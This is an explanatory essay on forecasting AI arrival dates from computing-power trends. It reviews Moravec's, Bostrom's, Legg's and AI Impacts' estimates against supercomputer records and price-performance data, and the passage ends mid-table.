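# Forecasting AI from Hardware Trends: Which Measure of Computing Power Matters

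## How a forecast gets from computing power to a date

Many forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence are based on a comparison between computers and the human brain. The forecaster estimates how much computing power (compute, for short) a machine would need to do what a brain does, finds out how much current machines have, and projects the growth of hardware forward to the date when machines will have enough. Two of the best-known examples are the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Later forecasters used the same method with different inputs. Some of them also forecast transformative AI instead of human-level AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

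Such a forecast has three inputs. The hardware requirement, R, is the computing power that the forecaster assumes the AI needs. The present level, C, is the computing power of some chosen machine today. The doubling time, D, is the number of years that C takes to double. After t years the chosen machine has C × 2^(t/D), and setting this equal to R and solving for t gives the crossing date, when the trend reaches the requirement:

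crossing date = today + D × log₂(R / C)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Suppose today's machine has a thousandth of the required computing power (an invented figure). Ten doublings multiply computing power by 1,024, so the wait is about 10 years if D is one year and 20 if D is two.

Because of the logarithm, a large error in R or C causes only a modest error in the date. A tenfold error shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, which is 3.3 years at a doubling time of 12 months and five years at 18 months. Bostrom relies on this when he says that raising his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold would add only three to five years. An error in D is worse because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait. Closing a large gap also requires the hardware trend to hold for a long time, and Bostrom doubted that the trend had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years.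 At 18 months per doubling, fifteen years covers only a thousandfold gap.

The formula has a second form, for the case where AI researchers do not have the machine whose growth the forecaster extrapolates. If they have 1/g of its power, their crossing date comes later by the access lag:

access lag = D × log₂(g)

A hundredfold gap delays the forecast date by 6.6 doublings, which is between six and seven years if D is one year and about thirteen if D is two years. Bostrom allowed "up to an additional decade" between the first sufficient supercomputer and AI researchers' access to one, depending on funding. By the same formula, a ten-year lag means that researchers have about a thousandth of the top machine's power if D is 12 months, and about a hundredth if D is 18 months. These calculations assume that g stays constant. If researchers' machines improve more slowly than the record-holder,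 the gap widens every year, and the forecaster needs separate values of C and D for those machines.

### Rates and totals

The usual unit in recent work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measure an amount of computation, and FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measure its rate. Older forecasts use millions of instructions per second, or MIPS (100 million MIPS is 10¹⁴ instructions per second). People often compare instructions with FLOP as if the two were equal. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) notes that earlier estimates of the brain use different basic units and does not try to convert between them. The difference may not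 matter much at the precision of these forecasts, but it is a reason not to draw conclusions from a factor of two or three.

Confusing a rate with a total is a far bigger mistake. A brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, makes this conversion and then raises the figure to 10²⁴ FLOP a year on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, multiplies 10¹⁶ operations per second by the 18 years it takes to raise an adult and gets roughly 10²⁵ operations.

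A requirement in FLOP/s concerns running an AI at a given speed, while a requirement in FLOP usually concerns training it, the long computation that produces the finished system. In Carlsmith's example, an image classifier uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as many. Some later forecasts state R as a total number of training operations, so C must also be a total, calculated by multiplying the hardware's rate by the time it runs. A year contains about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a forecaster who compares a year's total with a rate makes an error of nearly 25 doublings. The spelling "FLOPS" makes this mistake easy because some writers use it for the rate and others for the plural of FLOP, and *On AI and Compute* uses it for both.

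### Moore's law

For D, the early forecasters used Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a microchip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Both statements are about how many transistors fit into an area, but a forecast needs the speed or cost of a computer.

The main text of Bostrom's paper gives Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. In a note, Bostrom acknowledges that it is unclear exactly what the law says and proposes using the name for exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Treating transistor density and speed as interchangeable did little harm in the 1990s, because the two had risen together. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of posts on forecasting with compute, says that the speed of ordinary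 processors stopped keeping pace with transistor counts around 2005. AI meanwhile moved to graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel, and gained more computing power than transistor counts alone would have suggested. Estimates of computing power based on transistor counts can therefore be too high or too low.

The doubling time has changed even for a single quantity. According to Moravec, computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Closing a thousandfold gap would take 20, 15 or 10 years at those rates.

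### Estimates of the brain

The remaining quantity is R, which Moravec estimated from the retina, nervous tissue whose work engineers had already learned to imitate. About a million nerve fibres leave the human retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten such images per second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 instructions for each such detection. A million detections, ten times a second, at 100 instructions each, come to a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put R at 100 million MIPS.

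The last multiplication is the weakest step. Moravec scales by volume, but by his own counts the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given 1 million MIPS and made the crossing date 6.6 doublings earlier. He checks his figure against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the figure for the brain, and Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. That may be right, but nobody had measured the fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. Carlsmith gives estimates of this type less weight, partly because the rest of the brain may not resemble the retina and partly because it is uncertain how much computation would reproduce everything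 the retina does.

Moravec's figure also depends on very good programming. It allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he says is probably too few to simulate a real one. He has in mind programs that imitate the combined work of a thousand neurons at a time.

Bostrom based his estimate on synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second through each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second, in effect treating each bit as one operation. He considered this close to an upper bound because many neurons often fire together to carry a single message above the noise. His lower bound was Moravec's 10¹⁴. The two bounds are ten doublings apart, which is why his dates for the top supercomputer run from 2004 to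 2024.

The figure of 100 signals per second now looks too high. Carlsmith cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie in which an average of 1.8 signals per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1. That change alone cuts Bostrom's total by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and brings it most of the way down to Moravec's.

Carlsmith estimates that matching the brain's performance takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and says the question has no canonical answer.

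Some published estimates are much higher. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, a spread of 53 doublings. But these are not all estimates of the same thing. Many of the highest are for simulating the brain's physical workings, and they rise with the level of detail. For the three levels that participants in a workshop on brain emulation thought most plausible, the estimates were 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. *On AI and Compute* argues that this detail is irrelevant to matching what a brain can do. That seems right for a forecast of AI, though it would be wrong for a forecast of brain emulation.

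A single number for speed also leaves out memory and communication within the machine. Moravec and Bostrom could focus on speed because computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, and warns against concluding from his estimates that any particular computer would be enough. This limitation matters for simulations of mammalian brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) identifies memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for these simulations, ahead of raw processing power.

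### Hardware is not software

A machine that reaches R still needs a program. Carlsmith's headline estimate is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough given the right software, "which may be very hard to create". By his figures, a graphics processor costing about $10,000 in 2020 already ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly what Moravec had estimated was needed, but no one was running a human-level AI on one. The crossing date is when the hardware becomes sufficient, so using it to forecast AI requires a further assumption about how soon the software follows.

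The early forecasts by Bostrom and Moravec each included an assumption about how software would progress. Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that neuroscience would need about fifteen years to learn enough of the brain's basic principles to copy them. Moravec thought computing power set the pace, and pointed to programs that had begun to read text and recognise speech as researchers' machines grew faster. Machine learning has since made it clearer how more computing power could lead to better software, because training uses computation and data to produce software that no one would know how to write by hand. Part of the software problem therefore becomes a hardware problem, though how large a part depends on what models can learn through training.

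The formula can account for better algorithms by letting the requirement, R, fall over time. If R halves every H years while C doubles every D years, the gap closes at 1/D + 1/H doublings a year. *Transformative AI and Compute* cites a 16-month halving time for the computation needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Combined with a two-year hardware doubling, that rate would close a thousandfold gap in eight years instead of twenty. Borrowing this rate is risky, however, because researchers measured it on a task that programs could already do, and no comparable measurement exists for abilities that no program yet has.

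### Whose computer

A forecaster must still choose C and a matching D, since different machines improve at different rates. Moravec applied the same requirement to two kinds of machine. He thought the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain and would pass it within a decade, while a computer costing about $1,000 would match it in the 2020s. He preferred the later date because he saw no sense in using a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when millions of humans were available.

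Forecasters use five main measures of computing power. The first is the peak throughput of the world's fastest supercomputer, the most operations per second it could do with every processor always busy, which can be used to estimate when a sufficient machine will exist somewhere. The second is price-performance, the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, which can be used to estimate when such a machine will come within a given budget. The third is the power of the computer that an ordinary AI researcher uses, on the theory that people cannot develop programs they cannot run. The fourth is the training compute of the largest run, meaning all the operations that go into one model, which measures how much computing the best-funded developers have put into a single system. The fifth is experiment compute, the share of a company's computing power that its researchers use to test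 ideas, as distinct from final training runs and serving customers. It matters most to forecasters who expect progress to depend on how many ideas researchers can try.

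## Peak throughput of the fastest supercomputers

The world's fastest computer is the natural place to look for the earliest date at which anyone could have enough hardware. The public record of that machine is the TOP500 list, which started in June 1993 and now comes out twice a year, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). It ranks machines by their best result on Linpack, a test that involves solving a dense system of linear equations (one in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation). Owners may choose the problem size and tune the software, as TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* explains, so a score shows what the machine can do on work that suits it. The test uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant digits, the precision traditionally used in scientific simulations.

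Every entry has two speeds, usually called Rpeak and Rmax (Indiana University, *In high-performance computing, what are Rmax and Rpeak?*). Rpeak is the peak throughput, which engineers calculate from the number of processors and the speed of each. Rmax is the speed the machine reached on Linpack. It measures sustained throughput, the speed achieved on a real program, though Linpack is a very favourable one.

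TOP500 ranks machines by Rmax, and ranking them by peak would change the order. LineShine, a Chinese machine that took first place in June 2026, reached 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), about 80% of its peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has a higher peak (2.821 exaflop/s, compared with LineShine's 2.736) but reached only 1.809. Among the top ten machines, the share of peak achieved on Linpack ranges from 51% to 82%.

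Forecasters liked this series because a single test, run over several decades, supplies two of the three inputs to the crossing-date formula: the present level and the doubling time. They also needed no assumption about budgets, because the record already reflects what the richest buyer was willing to pay for. But the list covers only machines whose owners submit results, as The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) points out, so the leader's score is a lower bound on the speed of the fastest machine in existence. LineShine entered the list in first place and was China's first listing in three years, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

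### The record since 1997

TOP500 (2026) published its newest list on 16 November 2026. The top ten are the same as in June, and LineShine is still first at 2.198 exaflop/s. A year earlier, El Capitan led with 1.809 exaflop/s in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). The record therefore rose by about 22% in a year, a rate that would double it in three and a half years. A single year is weak evidence because the record moves in jumps when new machines open, but the longer series also shows a slowdown.

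| Date | Fastest machine | Operations per second | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | ASCI Red | 1.5 × 10¹² | |
| October 2005 | Blue Gene/L | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 13 months |
| June 2014 | Tianhe-2 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 15 months |
| November 2020 | Fugaku | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 21 months |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 31 months |

The first two speeds are the ones Bostrom used. The third comes from The Register (2014), which also quoted the list's compilers as saying that overall growth was at a historical low. The fourth is the speed of Fugaku, which TOP500 (2020) ranked first. That list had what was then the smallest number of new entries since 1993.

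A supercomputer gets faster when its builders use better chips and when they use more of them. Using more chips once made the combined speed of the 500 machines on the TOP500 list grow somewhat faster than Moore's law, but TOP500 noted that it had grown more slowly than Moore's law since about 2013. Growth at the bottom of the list slowed as well. According to figures that Solar Daily reported in 2014, the speed of the last-place machine grew 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and 55% a year after that. Between November 2020 and November 2026, the speed needed to get onto the list rose from 1.32 to 2.857 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), or about 14% a year.

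Hardware in general has not slowed down this much. The combined speed of the list rose only 4.4% in the six months to November 2026, to 19.57 exaflop/s. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes the slow growth to AI data centres, which now take most of the new chips. The list's compilers also say that growth has shifted to "AI factories", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). The list includes a few company machines, such as Microsoft's Eagle in seventh place, but most of the supercomputers that companies own for AI are missing from it. In the 1990s the top of the list was a fair guide to the most computing power anyone had in one place, but now it mostly shows what governments buy for science and weapons research.

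### Bostrom's dates

Bostrom began with the supercomputer record of December 1997, 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴, was 67 times higher, or about six doublings. The record would reach that level at the start of 2004 if it doubled every 12 months, and at the start of 2007 if it doubled every 18 months. Bostrom gave the range as 2004 to 2008. His upper estimate for the brain, 10¹⁷, was another ten doublings away, which at the same rates would take until the start of 2014 or the start of 2022. His published dates, 2015 and 2024, are a year or two later.

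Bostrom allowed up to a decade for AI researchers to get access to such computers, which puts the latest dates at 2018 for the lower estimate and 2034 for the upper one. He expected a shorter wait if funding agencies came to appreciate what human-level AI could do.

A second paper, *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000), used a more conservative doubling time of two years and still concluded that the fastest supercomputer would reach the upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second before 2019. It allowed only "a few years" before AI researchers had the same power. The date was earlier despite the slower growth because the projection started from Blue Gene, a machine that IBM planned to run at over 10¹⁵ operations per second by about 2005. Going from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ takes 6.6 doublings, or a little over 13 years. Starting from the fastest machine of 2000, at about 10¹³, would have given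 a date of 2026 or 2027.

The hardware forecasts did well. In a postscript of October 2005 Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had attained 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which put the lower crossing inside his range. The upper crossing came in June 2018, when Summit, at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, scored 122 petaflop/s on Linpack. That is inside the range of the first paper and just in time for the second. (By theoretical peak the record had passed 10¹⁷ two years earlier. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a peak of 125 petaflop/s in 2016, but scored 93.)

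The second paper was right partly by luck. Blue Gene/L had only about a quarter of the planned speed in 2005, which would have delayed the crossing to about 2023 with a two-year doubling time. But the record doubled about every 17 months between 2005 and 2018, and this faster growth made up for the lower start.

AI did not change noticeably at either crossing. Bostrom wrote in an October 2005 postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years, and he wrote much the same in March 2008. AI did progress on particular tasks. Computers had been beating the best human chess players for some years, and in October 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile race course in the Nevada desert. But the best Go programs still lost to good amateurs.

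By June 2018, programs had beaten the world's best Go players and could sort photographs about as accurately as people on standard tests. OpenAI published its first GPT language model in the same month that Summit topped the list. The model needed further training for each kind of language task, and nobody considered it as intelligent as a human.

These results show that the date when the world's fastest supercomputer reaches an estimate of the brain's computing power is little help in forecasting AI. Three explanations fit the absence of human-level AI in 2005 equally well: the brain needs more than 10¹⁴ operations per second, nobody knew how to write the program, or the people who might have written it were not using Blue Gene/L. The results do not refute Bostrom, who forecast hardware and treated software as a separate problem. In 2000 he had already moved away from using the fastest machine's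 speed, deciding that the computing power a fixed sum buys was the better basis. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

### Legg's forecast

At the end of 2009, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year, plotted fifty years of estimated Linpack scores for the fastest computers in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009). He predicted that the trend would roughly hold for another decade, reaching about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020. He also thought the record was heading for 10²⁰ FLOP/s before 2030, even if growth slowed somewhat after 2020.

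The first prediction was nearly right. Fugaku led the November 2020 list with 4.4 × 10¹⁷, a little over one doubling short of 10¹⁸, which the record passed in 2022 when the American machine Frontier took first place. The second prediction now looks very unlikely to come true. LineShine is 5.5 doublings below 10²⁰, so the record would have to double about every seven months to reach that level by the end of 2029. At the pace of the last six years, it would do so in about 2041.

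Bostrom had set a hardware requirement and looked for when supercomputers would meet it. Legg instead concluded from the graph that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" in whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the range of human abilities, was possible. He thought the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help them search for those algorithms, and would allow the ones they found to be less efficient.

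His dates for AGI therefore came from his reading of neuroscience and machine learning. He thought 2025 the most likely year, had a mean of 2028, and gave a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman, who writes on the future of AI, questioned why the range was so narrow when other well-informed people had very different views. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both fields mostly agreed with him, but admitted that they were quite likely a biased sample. 2025 has passed without general agreement that anyone has built AGI, though Legg had also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened. Most of the probability in his range fell before 2030, so the forecast will soon be easier to judge.

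His view of computing power has held up less well. Language models improved over the following decade in large part because developers trained them with far more computation. That fits what he wrote about computing power as a tool better than his statement that it was no longer the issue.

Legg also says in the post that he had seen a PC with two high-end graphics cards multiply matrices of 32-bit numbers at around 10¹³ FLOP/s. Ten such PCs would, on paper, have had the power that Moravec thought a brain needs, only four years after Blue Gene/L reached it. Bostrom's allowance of up to a decade for the access lag was therefore generous for the lower estimate, provided that the researcher's program suited graphics cards and ran well across ten separate machines.

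### What a program gets from the machine

A program rarely keeps all the processors of a large machine busy, so a forecaster who uses peak throughput as C will get a crossing date that is too early. If programs always achieved the same fraction of peak, the correction would be simple. At 40% of peak, for example, the date would be 1.3 doubling times later, and the doubling time D would not change. The error is more serious if the fraction falls over time, because usable power then grows more slowly than peak power and the forecaster has the wrong D as well.

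Moravec described an extreme case in his reply to Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. In 1992, while on sabbatical at Thinking Machines, he tried to run a robot program on the company's CM-2 Connection Machine, a parallel computer with 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. The program combined sensor readings into a map of the surrounding space. The readings and the map were separate grids, which the program had to repeatedly line up in different positions, and each time the processors had to exchange data over slow links. Moravec tried half a dozen ways of arranging the work and never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation, a Sparc-2, ran at 20 MIPS, so two of them would have done as well for much less money and trouble.

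According to Moravec, other users had the same experience, and the CM-2s in AI laboratories saw very little use. The machine was very good at problems that fitted its grid, but a robotics forecast based on its full speed would have counted computing power that roboticists could not use.

Peak throughput also doesn't match the way Moravec measured the hardware requirement. He took his MIPS figures for recent machines from collections of test programs that exercise memory as well as arithmetic, and he thought these figures were representative of the speed most programs get. He based his requirement for the brain on working robot vision programs. Both are closer to sustained throughput than to peak, so a fair comparison needs a sustained figure for the supercomputer as well.

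#### Memory and communication

Linpack measures sustained throughput under favorable conditions, since a processor solving dense equations can do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. TOP500 also publishes results for a harder test, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG), in which most of the coefficients in the equations are zero. The processors do little arithmetic on each number and spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, but its score of 22 petaflop/s is 1% of its Linpack score.

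Performance has also grown more slowly on HPCG than on Linpack. Fugaku, the leader in 2020, still ranks third on HPCG with 16 petaflop/s. The best HPCG result has risen by less than 40% in six years, while the best Linpack result has risen fivefold. At that rate, HPCG performance takes about 13 years to double. The HPCG record of 22 petaflop/s (2.2 × 10¹⁶) is still below Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷, two years after the last date he gave for reaching it.

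The better test depends on the program. Today's neural networks mostly multiply dense matrices, which resembles the work in Linpack, so HPCG greatly understates how fast a supercomputer can run them. A simulation of a brain, in which each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, would probably have more in common with HPCG. Bostrom's upper estimate assumed a simulation of individual neurons, and it is doubtful that supercomputers could run that kind of program at the estimated speed in 2018.

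#### Number precision

The 64-bit standard distorts the series in the opposite direction, making the Linpack record understate both the level and the growth of the computing power available for neural networks. A processor calculates with short numbers faster than with long ones, and also moves them around faster. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that a trained network can often run on 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers with no significant loss of accuracy. Chip makers have designed for this. When Nvidia replaced its V100 chip with the A100, it doubled memory bandwidth and the speed of the low-precision units that AI uses, but improved 64-bit arithmetic only slightly.

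A third TOP500 test, HPL-MxP, lets a machine do most of the work in low-precision numbers and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy. El Capitan leads with 16.7 exaflop/s, 9.6 times its speed in ordinary Linpack. LineShine, which has no accelerator chips, runs only 3.6 times as fast as in Linpack and comes fourth. A machine at the Japanese company SoftBank, built with Nvidia's B200 chips, runs 24 times as fast and rises from 21st place to seventh. Experts told The Express Tribune that LineShine's first place in Linpack might reflect China's wish to be self-sufficient in computing more than its position in AI, and these results support that view.

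The choice of number format can move the date when supercomputers reach a given requirement by several years. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom mentioned a more demanding requirement of about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. That figure was based on Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate brain tissue in fine detail, and assumed the simulation was scaled up to a whole brain in real time. The ordinary Linpack record is a ninth of that, and at the recent pace it would reach the requirement in about 2035. In mixed precision, El Capitan is already most of the way there, but the benchmark does not show whether such a detailed simulation would work with lower-precision numbers.

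#### Utilisation in training

For AI, the most relevant sustained figure is model FLOP utilisation, the share of the chips' peak operations per second that developers achieve when they train a large model. It counts only the operations that the model's own calculations require. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024. Well-tuned training typically achieves 35–50%, and poorly tuned training can fall to 10–20%. A forecaster who ignored utilisation would be between one and about three doublings too early, or a year and a half to five years if the doubling time is 18 months.

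By 2026 there was a reasonable case that peak figures track usable performance less well than they used to, so a fixed correction from one to the other is becoming harder to defend. This is partly because developers can now get much more out of a chip without any change in its peak. For example, in a system that Nvidia announced in 2025, some chips handle the part of answering a query that needs the most arithmetic and others handle the part that needs the most memory traffic, so fewer processors are idle.

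AI chips have also become less alike, which makes peak throughput a less reliable guide to usable performance. Most keep their data in separate memory modules, and the speed of that connection often limits them. Groq, a chip company, puts the memory on the processor itself and moves data roughly fifteen times as fast as Nvidia's B200. FuriosaAI builds its chip around a more complex basic operation than ordinary matrix multiplication, so even its operation counts are not directly comparable with those of other chips. Because the ratio of usable to peak performance varies between designs, a forecaster cannot assume that the ratio from past machines still holds. The error from doing so is probably small for the next year or two, because graphics processors and their close relatives still do most AI computing. It matters more for a forecast that extends the peak trend into the 2030s.

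## Computing power per dollar

A short identity separates the two causes of the supercomputer record's growth, better chips and larger budgets:

computing power = price-performance × money spent

The usual unit of price-performance is FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price. A supercomputer's power is its price-performance multiplied by its budget, so if both double every two years, the power of new machines doubles every year. Extrapolating the supercomputer record therefore means extrapolating budgets too, and budgets cannot outgrow the economy forever. Forecasters who use a price series instead project only how much computing power a fixed sum will buy.

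How much of the growth in computing power comes from spending and how much from price-performance varies a great deal. Bostrom mentions two supercomputers that the US government ordered in the late 1990s, one running at 3 × 10¹² operations per second for $94 million and a later one at 10¹³ for $85 million. Computing power more than tripled while the price fell, so the whole gain came from price-performance. For AI chips sold since 2023, most of the growth came from spending. According to figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on these chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Computing power per dollar rose only 2.5-fold. The computing power sold per quarter therefore grew about fortyfold, or 5.3 doublings, and four of those came from spending.

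### Moravec's thousand-dollar machine

Moravec preferred a price series because he thought supercomputers were too valuable to use for imitating a person. Scientists needed them for physical simulations that cheaper machines couldn't run. Moravec wrote that human-like machines "will make economic sense only when they cost less than humans", which he estimated would happen when the machine's "brain" cost about $1,000.

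He then plotted the MIPS that $1,000 bought, using 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The figure rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, and the curve was still getting steeper. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so his requirement of 100 million MIPS was 26.6 doublings away. He predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030, which requires a doubling about every 18 months from 1990. He thought computing power per dollar was already doubling every 12 months, so his prediction allowed for some slowdown.

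In the same round of published comments as Hanson, David Villa objected that a $20 million artificial human would be well worth the money. It would prove that human-level AI was possible, which serious thinkers such as the physicist Roger Penrose doubted, and governments had spent far more on testing theories of particle physics. If $20 million bought an AI close to human-level intelligence, $30 or $40 million might buy one that surpassed it. That AI could then help design better and cheaper successors.

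Moravec replied that nobody with the money would see it that way. Atomic physics had been a poorly funded curiosity until the bomb gave governments a reason to care, and few people outside AI expected anything comparable from AI. He thought the true cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, because whoever buys such a computer must also keep it supplied with work. Governments had funded AI on a national scale in the 1960s, for automatic translation and the management of nuclear war, but the hardware fell so far short of what was needed that even this money was not enough. He also pointed out that computing power grows exponentially with time but only linearly with money. He preferred to work patiently towards AI around 2020 than to campaign for a crash project that might bring it "a few years sooner".

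"A few years" is right for a modest increase in budget, since ten times the money saves only 3.3 doublings. But $20 million is 20,000 times $1,000, which saves 14 doublings, or 14 to 21 years at 12 to 18 months per doubling. Moravec's case therefore depended mainly on his prediction that funders would not pay. That prediction has proved badly wrong, since buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in a single quarter.

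Moravec's own paper contains a good reason why they did pay. He noted that a trained program can be copied, whereas an animal has to learn everything for itself. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own processor, to do the training and pass the results on to vast numbers of cheap robots. The cost of the large computers would then be spread over all the copies, so the $1,000 limit makes sense for running an AI but not for training one.

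### Which sum to fix

Bostrom chose a much larger sum, "say, 100 million dollars." In a postscript of August 2000, he wrote that the computing power this sum can buy is the relevant quantity for guessing when superintelligence will arrive. He had just learned of IBM's plans for Blue Gene, which was to get its speed from a huge number of processors rather than faster ones. Once designers can add processors freely, the speed of each one matters less than the cost of the whole machine. He thought computing power per dollar might grow at a different pace from processor speed in the future.

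Bostrom's sum is 100,000 times Moravec's. With the same brain estimate and price trend, that difference alone brings the crossing date forward by 16.6 doublings, or 17 to 25 years. Bostrom's sum was close to what governments were then paying for a leading supercomputer, so in 2000 his measure and the supercomputer record gave nearly the same starting point. The two have since diverged slightly. AI Impacts found that a top supercomputer cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s in 2017, which puts the cost of Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at $300 million. The supercomputer record passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, but a buyer with $100 million probably had to wait somewhat longer.

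Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, considered what the work is worth, which neither man had done in deriving his sum, and found Moravec's threshold puzzlingly low. A $1,000 brain that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and its work would be worth several hundred times that. She expected someone to build an AI by the time it cost about $1 million, roughly what a machine would earn doing $50-an-hour work for three years. At the price trend she used, raising the threshold a thousandfold makes the predicted date a little over a decade earlier.

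Grace calculated that hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power cost about $3 an hour in 2015, and that it had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour human in about 2009. She wrote that if his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". This price comparison tests Moravec's reasoning better than supercomputers passing his estimate in 2005 did, because lack of money can no longer explain the absence of AI.

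AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) developed the comparison with wages into a forecast of "human-level hardware", meaning hardware that does as much computation as a brain for no more money. It takes a human wage of roughly $100 an hour and assumes that a computer lasts about three years. Three years contain about 26,000 hours, so a buyer could pay $2.6 million for a machine that replaced one person, provided that it had paid work day and night. The brain estimate is 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. It comes from a benchmark of how fast computers pass messages around a network, which AI Impacts uses as a proxy for computing in general. Dividing by $2.6 million gives the price-performance that hardware must reach:

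- H, the human level, is 4 × 10⁹ to 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar.
- C, cheap hardware in 2017, is 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.
- R, the yearly growth factor, is 1.16 to 1.78.

The waiting time is then log_R(H/C), which is the crossing-date formula with both quantities stated per dollar. The most extreme combinations of values put the crossing between 14 years before 2017 and 41 years after it. When AI Impacts used probability distributions instead of end points, the range was 14 years before to 22 years after. A much wider set of brain estimates gave a range of 31 years before to 99 years after. AI Impacts gave the narrower set a weight of 60% and estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would arrive later. The group says it is not confident in these numbers. It also treats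 the early part of the range as some evidence that hardware matters less than people suppose, since the hardware may have arrived without the AI.

A wage is a sensible threshold for replacing workers, but the first human-level AI would be worth more to its owner than one more employee. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), a blog post, guesses that large organisations would start paying for it once the cost fell to between $100,000 and $1 million an hour. If human-level AI requires 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a budget of $500,000 an hour was about enough when the post appeared. If it requires 10²² FLOP/s, the highest figure the post considers, and prices follow the slowest trend, that budget would not be enough until 2063. According to the post, nobody seemed willing to pay $500,000 an hour at the time.

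### How fast prices have fallen

The growth rate is surprisingly hard to determine. Moravec's 12-month doubling time was a fair description of the period he lived through. AI Impacts (2017) reports a tenfold gain every four years over the preceding quarter century, but found a much slower rate in the most recent data.

| Series | Time for a tenfold gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computers in general, 75-year trend (AI Impacts) | 8 years | 2.4 years |
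| Computers in general, 25-year trend (AI Impacts) | 4 years | 1.2 years |
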